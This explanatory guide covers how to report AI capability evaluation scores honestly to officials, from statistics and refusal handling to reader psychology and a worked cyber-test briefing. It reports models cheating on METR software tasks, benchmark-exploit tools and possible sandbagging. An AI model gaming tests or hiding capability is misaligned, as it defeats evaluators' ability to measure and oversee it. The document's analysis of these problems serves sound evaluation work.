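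When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, the model cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR counted those runs. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model could complete tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the cheating runs raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure.

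METR does not regard any of these figures as robust, and even 11.3 hours may not be a lower bound. It is too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks where METR caught it cheating, but any cheating that METR missed makes it too high. 5 hours is a better choice for someone who needs a cautious number, but even that is safe only if METR caught nearly all the cheating.

Wang and colleagues built a tool that searches a benchmark for weaknesses and then writes a cheat, and they ran it on ten popular tests of AI agents. On nine of them, the cheats earned near-perfect scores without solving a single task. This shows what the graders would accept, but ordinary models may never find most of these cheats. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, the researchers' repairs cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly all to less than a tenth.

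CAISI points out that reading a few transcripts isn't enough, because successful cheating is infrequent. If a model cheats successfully in 1% of runs, someone who reads 20 randomly chosen transcripts has an 82% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires reading about 300. CAISI therefore suggests using AI tools to search all the transcripts, alongside human review. It also tells testers to close loopholes and put clear rules in the prompt, so that a misunderstanding of the task can't explain why a model broke a rule.

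### The best of many runs

ExploitBench gives a model five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt takes control of the target. That scoring suits an attacker who can retry, but it doesn't measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The two can differ widely. In Irregular's tests of Astra, which OpenAI includes in the system card, the model solved nine of ten long hacking scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The 90% figure is accurate, but an official could misread it as meaning that the model succeeds on nearly every attempt.

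Trying several set-ups and reporting the best score causes a less obvious error. Suppose testers run each of ten prompts ten times, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30%. On average, the highest-scoring prompt will score 53% by luck alone.

Choosing the prompt on a separate development set prevents this. If testers have already used the test tasks to choose a prompt, they can run that prompt again and report only the new runs.

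Companies can also choose which version of a model to report scores for. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build that the public couldn't use. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the company had fudged the results. A score from an internal build may be a sound lower bound for that build, but not for the model that people can download.

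Reporting the highest score is sometimes the cautious choice. On another protein test, Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35, and OpenAI put the higher score in its table. OpenAI was trying to show that the model fell short of the 0.60 threshold, and the higher score made that harder. If the claim had been that the model could score "at least" a certain amount, choosing the higher score would have been less cautious.

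### What to do with refusals

Astra declines many questions about dangerous biology. OpenAI reports two scores for its tests of laboratory knowledge. Refusals count as failures in the raw score and as successes in the refusal-adjusted score.

| Test | Threshold | Raw score | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
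| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment changes the verdict only on the tacit-knowledge test, which covers what people usually learn by working in a laboratory. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The two percentages correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so Astra answered 38 correctly, got 6 wrong, and refused or only partly answered 16.

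To reach the 80% threshold, Astra would have needed 48 correct answers, which means getting 10 of the 16 refused questions right. Random guessing would have got about 4 of them right, for a score of 70%. If Astra had done as well on the refused questions as on the ones it answered, it would have got about 14 right, for a score of 86%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, in effect makes this second assumption by leaving refused questions out of its scores. The same answers can therefore yield 63%, 86% or 90%, depending on the adjustment method, so a report that gives only one of these figures has to name the method.

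OpenAI calls the score with refusals counted as successes a "conservative upper bound on performance". It is an upper bound only on what Astra would have scored in this run if it had answered every question. With fine-tuning, more attempts or better tools, the model might also correct some of its six wrong answers and score higher on the same 60 questions. The calculation depends on detecting refusals, and a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer would look like one that didn't know. No score on a multiple-choice test can put an upper bound on how much the model might help someone in a laboratory. In the same chapter, OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on potential capabilities.

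The adjusted score doesn't belong after "at least" either, since Astra may not know the answers it declined to give. Testers can justify reporting "at least 63% on this test" but not "at least 90%". They could narrow the range by giving the same questions to a version trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did for its more advanced biology tests.

### Luck and small samples

A model with no relevant knowledge scores about 25% by guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so a raw score of 30% is almost no evidence of ability. On open-ended tasks guessing rarely works, but luck still matters when there are few runs. If a model succeeds in 3 runs out of 10, its true success rate might be well below 30%.

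A one-sided confidence bound gives the low end. Let k be the number of successes in n independent runs. The 95% lower bound L is the success rate at which k or more successes would happen only 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) Lⁱ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For 3 successes in 10 runs, L is 8.7%. At that rate the model would have no successes 40% of the time, one success 38% of the time and two 17% of the time, which together make 95%. Ten runs with three successes therefore support only "at least about 9%".

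If a model fails all ten runs, the result gives no useful lower bound on its success rate, but it does give an upper bound. The highest success rate U that would still produce ten failures in a row 5% of the time satisfies (1 − U)¹⁰ = 0.05, so U is about 26%. The model may therefore still succeed one time in four. This bound applies only to the set-up the testers used, and the model could exceed it with a better set-up.

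| Successes | Raw rate | At least (95% confidence) | At most in this set-up (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | no useful bound | 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 9% | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% | no useful bound |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | no useful bound | 3% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% | 38% |

Each bound, taken alone, is right 95% of the time. Many test reports use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows to be unreliable below a few hundred questions. For a model that fails every run, that formula gives an error bar of zero. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also finds that Wilson and a Bayesian method called Jeffreys do well on small samples. The table uses the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, which is more cautious than Wilson's.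 For 3 successes in 10 runs, Wilson's method gives a lower bound of 13%. The cautious bound seems better for a sentence that begins "at least", provided the testers choose it before they see the results.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose testers run 20 tasks five times each and get 30 successes out of 100. If the model always passes six of the tasks and always fails the other 14, the repeats add no information about other tasks, and the evidence is 6 successes out of 20. The lower bound is then 14%, whereas 30 successes on 100 different tasks would have given 22%. Even the 14% bound applies only to tasks drawn at random from the same source.

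### From passing tests to usable work

Test tasks are often easier than real ones. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that the test build lacked some of the security protections in the public release. That result alone didn't show that Astra could break into the public release. OpenAI then asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Tests on simulated networks without active defenders have the same problem, and testers can't always fix it by repeating the test on a real network.

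Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many used whatever questions were easy to obtain. For example, questions from a mathematics contest that bans calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them doesn't predict success with larger numbers. The review ends with articles from 2024 and leaves out tests that companies release without a conference paper, so it may not describe the tests that governments run now.

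Grading mistakes can lower or raise a score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some have tests that demand details the instructions never mentioned, so they reject correct solutions and lower scores. Others have tests that barely check the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers chose this second fault as the main one for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the automated review found it in 4.1%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a separate audit in which the graders' limits increasingly dominated the reported scores. Because faulty tests can pass incomplete solutions, a score isn't automatically a lower bound even when the model didn't cheat.

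An AI may pass the tests without doing the job. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. Some rejections were for style, but others were because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

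Maintainers are not perfectly consistent. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had adopted, and METR adjusted for this. The models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their automatic score after the adjustment, and 35 points below without it. The study covers three projects, and the newest model it tested is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The automatic score was therefore too high as a measure of how much usable work the models produced. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of more, since they had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. With a better set-up, the rate of usable work might be above or below the automatic score.

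Test scores are even less direct evidence of how AI affects people's work. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could complete 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Those scores may have been accurate for the benchmark, but anyone who read them as a minimum gain in productivity would have wrongly expected these developers to work faster.

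### A checklist

1. Name the quantity: success on these items, ability at this kind of task, or effect in the world.
2. Search every successful run for copied answers and shortcuts, confirm the suspicious ones by hand, and count them as failures.
3. Check a sample of the remaining successes against what the task really required, in case the grader accepts incomplete work.
4. Count refusals as failures. On a multiple-choice test, compare the score with what guessing would earn.
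5. State how many attempts each task allowed and how many set-ups the testers tried. If they chose the set-up by its score on the test tasks, run it again.
6. For a claim about ability, use tasks that are newer than the model's training data and no easier than the real ones, and replace the raw score with the one-sided bound.
7. For a claim about effects in the world, find a study that measured those effects. If there isn't one, don't attach the test score to the claim.

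The answers decide which wording fits.

| Wording | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "At least" | The testers have removed or allowed for everything that could inflate the figure, so the errors that remain can only make it too low. | Astra's 38 correct answers out of 60 on an unpublished tacit-knowledge test, which support "at least 52%" on similar questions |
| "About" | Errors run in both directions, and someone has measured them well enough to give a range. | The share of test-passing patches that maintainers would accept, in METR's study |
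| "Unclear in either direction" | The figure may be inflated by an unknown amount, and it may also be too low. | The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, in METR's test |

Suppose the official's 30% came from 100 new, realistic tasks with one attempt at each, and a search of the 30 successes turns up four copied answers. The count falls to 26 out of 100, which gives a one-sided lower bound of about 19%. The official can then say that the model solves at least 19% of tasks like these. If nobody has searched the transcripts, the official can't tell whether 30% is too high or too low.

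## What readers understand by "at least"

Suppose the testers check the transcripts, do the statistics, and tell an official that the model solves "at least 19%" of tasks like these. Formally, that allows any figure from 19% to 100%. Most readers will probably assume a much narrower range.

In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of how people read uncertain statements, Teigen (2022) explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the listener needs. A climate scientist who predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees" could in principle mean 5 degrees, but listeners expect something more like 1.7, because a scientist with a much larger rise in mind would have named a higher figure.

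### How close is close?

Teigen argues this from Grice's rule without measuring it. Cummins, Sauerland and Solt (2012) tested it in *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions*. They recruited 1,200 people online and showed each of them one sentence from a newspaper about how many people had attended a public meeting on a new highway. Some participants guessed a single number and others gave a range.

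| Wording in the newspaper | Typical single guess | Typical top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 101 | 125 |
| More than 100 | 110 | 149 |
| At least 110 | 110 | 125 |
| More than 110 | 112 | 127.5 |
| At least 93 | 93 | 100 |
| More than 93 | 94 | 100 |

The median guess among people who read "at least 100" was 101. Several explained their reasoning in comments. One reason was that the paper would have said "more than 150" if more than 150 people had come. The roundness of the number also mattered. After "at least 93", the median upper end of the range was 100, the next round number.

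If people read test scores the same way, they take "at least 19%" to mean about 19%, and no more than 20%. Unfortunately, careful statistics tend to produce numbers like 19 rather than 20, so they may leave readers with the narrowest range of possible scores.

Readers can reasonably take "at least" to mean that the true figure isn't much higher when the speaker knows that figure, as a reporter who counted heads would. But testers who write "at least" usually don't know how high the score could go, so the lack of a higher figure in their report is no evidence that the model couldn't reach one. Few people who read that the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks was "at least 2 hours" would have guessed the 14 hours that AISI estimated with a larger token budget.

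Cummins and colleagues predicted that readers would be less inclined to assume that the truth lies just above a number if someone had already mentioned that number in the conversation, and they report that two further experiments supported this. For example, "London has more than 1,000 inhabitants" is an odd thing to say unprompted, but a reasonable answer to someone who asks for a settlement with more than 1,000 inhabitants. So if a law sets a threshold of 30% and an official asks whether the model reaches it, "at least 30%" answers the question, and the official has less reason to think the score is near 30%. If the threshold is 60% and the testers report "at least 40%", the 40 is a new number, and the official will probably assume the true score is close to it.

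People may read a number as a minimum even when "at least" is left out. Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, ran three experiments with 902, 431 and 755 people. In the first, participants read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians in a war zone and estimated exactly how many would survive. One version of the forecast said it was likely that half would survive, and the other said it was likely that half would die. Participants expected more survivors when the forecast was about surviving, which fits a reading of "half" as "at least half". If they had read "half" as exactly half, their estimates should have been about 500 in both versions. The pattern reversed when the forecast called the outcome unlikely.

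People who read "half" this way were no less coherent in their other answers, and in two of the experiments they were better with numbers. A numerate official may therefore already treat a plain "30%" as a minimum. Adding "at least" might then change the tone of the sentence more than it changes the official's estimate.

### Large, and perhaps rising

People who hear a lower limit tend to think of the quantity as large. Teigen's example is a product that costs between $100 and $150. A speaker who says it costs "at least $100" seems to be calling it expensive, and one who says "less than $150" seems to be calling it affordable, although the second number is higher.

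Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, tested this in three experiments with climate forecasts. In one task, participants suggested reasons for a glacier's stated chance of shrinking to half its size. Those who read "over 30%" mostly gave reasons for it to melt, while those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons for the melting to slow down. Pearson (2018), in *Investigating single bound probability estimates, motivated reasoning, and motivated memory*, a master's thesis at Oslo, gives more of the numbers. On average, people took "over 50%" to mean 52.4% and "under 70%" to mean 57%. Although they took "under 70%" to mean the higher probability, they thought the expert who said it did not expect the event and the expert who said "over 50%" did.

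Differences like this can change what people recommend. In an experiment that Teigen describes in the review, participants advised a patient on a controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. People take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30 to 35%. Of those who read only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

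Readers may also infer a trend. People who learn that tomorrow's temperature will be "above" some figure expect a warmer day than today. *When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2019) reports that when a forecaster revises a probability upward, people expect the next revision to go up as well. If a re-test raises a model's score from 30% to 42%, readers could likewise expect the next score to be higher. Sometimes they would be right, for instance if the score was still rising with the token budget. But if the score rose because the second test fixed a bug in the first, the increase isn't part of a trend.

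An official could read "at least 30%" and conclude that the true score is about 31%, and that this is high and rising. The first conclusion may greatly understate the elicitation gap. The second may cause needless alarm, since 30% is barely better than guessing on some multiple-choice tests.

The evidence for the alarm is weaker than the evidence for the closeness, though. *Framing of imprecise quantities* (Halberg and Teigen, 2009) reports, from three studies, that people use lower limits more often than upper limits and consider them more appropriate in a wide range of contexts. A speaker may say "more than" because the amount is large or because that is the normal way to approximate. Upper limits reveal more about the speaker's concerns, since listeners hear them as negations. So an official could easily take "at least 40%" as routine, while a company that writes "below 60%" is more clearly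 telling the reader not to worry.

One tester could report Astra's protein-test score as "at least 0.40" and another could report it as "below 0.60", the threshold, and both could be right. In research that Teigen reviews, experts who both gave lower limits, or both gave upper limits, seemed to agree more than experts who gave one of each, even when the two limits were compatible. An official who reads both reports might think the testers disagree about the model.

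### "Can" may sound like a maximum

Evaluators often write that a model "can" do something, meaning that it has done so at least once or at some stated rate. Readers may take this to be the most the model can do. In one line of experiments in Teigen's review, people learned that a batch of 100 batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They said that a battery *will* last 1.5 hours and *can* last 3.5 hours, the top of the range, even when only 5 to 10% of the batteries had lasted that long.

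Readers might therefore take "The model can complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes" to mean that 16 minutes is the most it can manage. AISI's 16-minute estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a deliberately small token budget, so it was not a maximum. The battery experiments asked about a spread of known outcomes rather than ability, so they are only suggestive evidence of how readers interpret claims about a model. But a tester who carefully reports a score as "at least" some value and then writes "can" in the next sentence may still lead readers to mistake the lower bound for a maximum.

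### What people remember

Officials rarely have the test report in front of them when they make a decision. Pearson tested what people remember after a short delay, in two small studies with 101 and 92 Americans. Participants read climate forecasts such as "more than 60% likely", answered questionnaires for about four minutes, and then filled in the missing probability from memory.

In the first study, between 40% and 63% of participants remembered the number, depending on the forecast and its wording, but at most 8% wrote down the accompanying "more than" or "less than". They may have thought the blank called only for a number, so the second study added a recognition test that offered the original wording among several alternatives. Of the 48 people who had read that a loss of polar bears was "more than 70%" likely, 12 picked "more than" and 30 picked "about". Those who had read "less than"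 did better, with 28 of 44 choosing correctly. On a second forecast, about temperature, most people in both groups chose the wrong wording.

Even so, participants in both studies rated "more than" forecasts as more credible overall after the delay, on a measure that combined how sure the scientist seemed with how serious the situation seemed. The samples were small, and Pearson excluded more than a quarter of the people recruited for each study. Still, an official who reads "at least 30%" could well tell a minister the next day that the model scores "about 30%", and sound rather worried about it.

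### Who looks right afterwards

Later tests sometimes reveal how far an early score fell short. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) examined how people judge forecasts once they know the outcome. In their first experiment, 250 Americans read about two geologists who predicted how far lava would flow from a volcano. Geologist A predicted 25 to 35 km and Geologist B predicted 5 to 55 km. Before the eruption, 88% of participants thought A was more certain, and about as many thought A had the more advanced model. The lava then flowed 45, 55 or 65 km, depending on the version. Participants judged A wrong in every version. They judged B largely correct at 45 km and equally so at 55 km, the upper limit of B's range, but much less correct at 65 km.

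In the second experiment, with 248 people, geologist A gave a 50% chance that floodwater would reach between 4 and 7 km, and geologist B gave a 90% chance that it would reach between 2 and 9 km. The two forecasts are compatible, and A's range should miss half the time. Yet when the water stopped outside A's range but within B's, participants rated A's correctness at an average of 3.17 out of 7 and B's at 6.06.

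These ranges had two ends, but the findings probably apply to ranges with one end too. If testers say "between 30% and 40%" and someone later gets 55% out of the same model, the testers look wrong. If they say "at least 30%", a later score above 30% won't make them look wrong. An evaluator who cares about reputation therefore has a reason to prefer the vaguer claim, even when a projection would be more useful to the official. The word "can" offers similar protection. In the last experiment, when the top of a range was only a value that "can" occur, participants regarded outcomes above it as consistent with the forecast too.

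The opposite worry is that officials will stop listening if testers keep warning that scores may rise and nothing much follows. None of these experiments measured whether false alarms reduce later response. The closest finding in Teigen's review is that people trust confident speakers more, but confidence backfires when people can check how accurate the speaker was.

It's also harder to say what counts as a false alarm for an AI score than for a storm. Forecasters know within days whether a storm warning was right. "At least 30%" describes a past test, and it stays true even if the score never rises. The warning attached to it can still be wrong, but an official may not find out for years, or ever if nobody tests the model again.

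### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Evaluators may hesitate to add that the score could be higher because they fear seeming incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested a similar fear.

In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only the estimate. Another also saw a numerical range, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The drop with the range was not significant. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell slightly with the verbal statement and did not fall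 with the range.

Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings vary), and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with the range and by 0.21 with the verbal statement. The pattern held for migration figures. People's views of migration affected how much they trusted those figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Giving the rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" did not significantly reduce trust in the number or in the statisticians.

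These results mostly support openness, but they don't quite cover "at least 30%", because none of the formats tested was a lower bound. A tester who has projected the score to a larger token budget can give a range, the format that did almost no harm in these experiments. A tester who can only say that the score "could be higher" is using something close to the verbal statement, which did the most harm. This is another reason to measure the elicitation gap.

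Van der Bles and colleagues point out that it is reasonable for people to trust a number less when they learn that it is uncertain, so a loss of trust isn't a reason to keep quiet about a gap that nobody has measured. Readers may not notice softer hints. Adding only the word "estimated" left people as sure of the figure as before. In the second experiment, people who read that the figure could be "a lot" higher or lower did not see it as significantly more uncertain than those who read "slightly".

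In two experiments on climate forecasts, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle (2015, *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*) found that people trusted an expert who narrowed an earlier range more than one who widened it. Honest AI testers may often have to widen theirs. If they project 30 to 42% and then discover that a new scaffold adds 20 points, the top of the range rises while the score they first measured stays the same.

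### "Cannot be ruled out"

Testers who have no number often use a phrase instead. Teigen cites "it cannot be ruled out" and "risk remains" as too vague to be useful. Such phrases are especially uninformative in reports on AI capabilities, because they are true after any test the model fails. In the earlier worked example, the chance that the model had the ability anyway was about 9% after a good test and 41% after a poor one.

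Readers may infer what a speaker left unsaid by guessing at the speaker's motives. Doctors sometimes say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, to soften the news, and patients often realise this. An official used to diplomatic language could take "cannot be ruled out" as a polite way of saying "likely", or as a lawyer's disclaimer that means nothing.

Some organisations, including the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and NATO, have tried to fix the problem by assigning numbers to words, though their scales differ slightly.

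| Position on the scale | EFSA (2018) | IPCC (2010) | NATO (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% | 60–90% |
| Middle of the scale | 33–66% | 33–66% | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% | 10–40% |
| Next step down | 5–10% | 0–10% | less than 10% |

On NATO's scale, the 9% case is "highly unlikely" and the 41% case is an "even chance". Both terms are far more informative than "cannot be ruled out".

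Readers don't reliably follow scales that assign probabilities to words. Chicago Policy Review's *Understanding Uncertainty* describes a study in which people's interpretations matched the IPCC's intended ranges only 27% of the time in the UK and 25% in Australia. A new scale based on how people use the words raised agreement by 63% in the UK and doubled it in Australia, but only to about half. Juanchich (2020) notes that, without a scale, some people think "unlikely" means a 5% chance and others 50%. Nationality and age seem to explain little of this variation. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* analyses data in which Americans' estimates for a given phrase were on average only 1.03 times those of Britons.

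Verbal probability scales also work less well for quantities such as test scores, because people use words like "improbable" for values outside the forecast range. When people are told that forecasters expect the sea to rise by 50 to 90 cm and are asked to name an "improbable" rise, they choose about 1 metre, which is outside the range and has almost no chance of happening. Similarly, a tester who projects a score of 30 to 42% and calls 42% "unlikely" may mean that it has a one-in-five chance, while the official takes it to mean that it won't happen.

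Calling an outcome "unlikely" can also make the science behind it look weaker. In eight experiments with 4,150 people, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that people saw less scientific consensus behind outcomes described as "unlikely" than behind those described as having "a small probability" (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*).

Many researchers recommend giving the word and the number together. Teigen's review cites a recommendation to put the number first, which may matter because people tend to keep their own sense of a word even after reading a numerical explanation of it. Testers also need to state what the number refers to, or "at least 30%" of test tasks may be misreported as a 30% chance of an attack by the time it reaches the minister.

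### From climate forecasts to AI scores

None of these experiments used AI test scores. The participants, where the studies describe them, were mostly members of the public who answered online for a small payment, not officials or legislators. Mandel and Kelly came closest to a government briefing by using a forecast from a fictional intelligence analyst, but their readers were ordinary Canadians and Americans.

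The tendency to expect a figure close to the stated one probably carries over best to test scores. It rests on a general habit of conversation, and it appeared even with attendance at a meeting. Expertise may not remove it, because an official who assumes that the testers are competent has more reason to think they would have reported a higher figure if there were one. The effect matters less near the top of the scale, since the true score can be at most ten points above a reported "at least 90%".

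The impression that "at least" gives of a large and rising quantity is harder to apply to AI test scores. Most people have some idea of what a warm day or a crowded hall is like, but few officials know whether 30% on a hacking test is a lot. They may therefore rely more on the wording, or ignore it and look for the nearest threshold. The findings on trust come mainly from official statistics, which have a long record that tests of AI models don't yet have.

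An evaluation institute could test how its own readers understand "at least" with little effort. It could send half of them a summary that says "at least 30%" and the other half the same summary with a projected range, then ask each reader for the highest score they would expect from the model and whether they would require stronger safeguards. If the first group answers 35% and the testers' own projection is 42%, the wording is leading readers to expect a lower score than the testers do.

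## Wording the finding for a briefing

An official may read only one paragraph about a test, so that paragraph needs to contain everything that could change the decision. Writing it in this order makes it harder to leave something out.

1. Say what the model did. This is the firmest evidence, and some readers will stop after the first sentence.
2. Give the model version, the date, the tools and the budget. The result belongs to that combination, and a reader who later meets a different result needs to know what changed.
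3. Say which way the figure is likely to move, by how much, for whom and at what cost. "Could be higher" is true of nearly every score, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two policies.
4. Give the evidence that points the other way. Readers who have just learned that a score may rise could assume that every other doubt also makes the model more dangerous.
5. Say what the test does not show. Officials care about real networks and real laboratories, and they will apply the result to them unless the writer stops them.
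6. Name the decision that the finding bears on. This depends on everything before it, and it often shows the writer which details to cut.

### Working through the Mythos Preview test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies so they could secure their software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the British government's test results the same month.

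In 3 of 10 attempts, the model took over the whole network in The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack. No model had finished it before. The attack involves stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. McFadyen and colleagues describe its goal as taking data out of a protected internal database.

AISI also reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete attacks account for 96 of the 220 steps completed across ten attempts, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps and usually got more than halfway. A briefing should give the number of complete attacks first, because someone in a hurry could turn 22 out of 32 steps into "a 69% success rate", more than double the 30% of attempts that succeeded.

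The model version mattered more than most readers could have guessed. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the first version had never completed, in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger version since 7 April. Officials who read the first results were therefore learning about a weaker model than the one already in use. Describing the tested model as a "pre-release version" would have given them some warning.

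Six successes against three are weak evidence of improvement on their own. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would finish at least this far ahead by chance about 18% of the time. The case for a real difference also depends on Cooling Tower and on the other tests that Epoch AI collected.

The budget was 100 million tokens per attempt. Results can look absurd if a briefing leaves out the token budget. AISI also gave the model capture-the-flag tasks, which involve breaking into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* puts its success rate at about 85% on "apprentice" tasks and about 93% on the harder "practitioner" tasks. The model probably did better on the harder tasks because AISI allowed 50 million tokens for them and only 2.5 million for the easier ones.

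Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to go further with more. AISI did not estimate how much further, and whoever writes the briefing should say so.

The answer to "for whom?" soon went out of date. In April, about 50 companies could use the model, according to The Decoder. AISI later found that the most capable hacking model with public weights trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. By August, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, stated that attacks like this one were no longer confined to a few closed models.

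AISI gives the budget in tokens, without a price, but a briefing writer can still work out how many attempts an attacker would need. At a success rate of 30%, one complete takeover takes about 3.3 attempts on average (1/0.3) and up to roughly 330 million tokens. At 9%, the cautious lower bound for three successes in ten, it would take about 11 attempts. Multiplying both numbers of attempts by the price of a run gives the cost range that an official needs.

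Some evidence points the other way. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates a company with industrial control systems like those in power plants and factories. AISI cautions that this doesn't show the model is bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. Evidence about stealth may matter more. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Months later, Irregular found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that in one set of Irregular's tests, the model's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks and 52% in evasion.

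Nobody was defending the network in AISI's test, and setting off alarms had no consequences. An attack that worked there might fail quickly against a company that monitors its systems. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. For this reason, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests of hacking ability include active defenders. The model also started with access to the network, so its success isn't evidence that it could have got in from outside.

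AISI advised organisations to maintain basic security measures, such as security updates, access controls and logging. That advice holds whether the model's true success rate is 10% or 60%, so officials don't need a more precise figure to decide whether to promote the advice. Judging whether a bank's closely monitored network is at risk requires a different test.

### Three versions

The shortest version gives only the score:

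> Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

An official could conclude that the model would break into a real company three times in ten, because the sentence omits that the test network had no defenders and that the model started inside it. Another might be reassured that the model failed most of the time. But an attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, and ten independent attempts would produce at least one 97% of the time.

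The second version adds a stock caveat:

> Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. This success rate is a lower bound, and better prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could raise it.

The caveat is true of the score on this simulation, but an official will probably apply it to real companies and conclude that the model would succeed against them at least 30% of the time. Active defenders could push that figure far below 30%. This mistake is worse than the one the first version invites, because the official now thinks the true figure can only be higher. The caveat also doesn't indicate how much higher the score could be, and readers tend to take "at least" to mean a number just above the stated one.

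The full version takes about 200 words:

> In April 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, told to attack a simulated corporate network, took it over completely in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done this before, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model started with access to the network and was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI expects a higher limit to improve the result but has not estimated by how much. The model did not complete the attack on a second simulated network, which includes industrial equipment. Neither network had defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences, so the test shows that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but not whether it could get in from outside or defeat good defences.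 About 50 companies can use the model today, and other developers will probably build similar ones. The result is a reason for organisations to fix basic security weaknesses now. Judging the risk to well-defended networks will require tests with active defenders.

An official can still misread this version, but the text now contradicts the most likely mistakes. This version omits the average of 22 steps because it wouldn't change the advice, and the capture-the-flag scores because they measure separate skills. Both belong in an annex.

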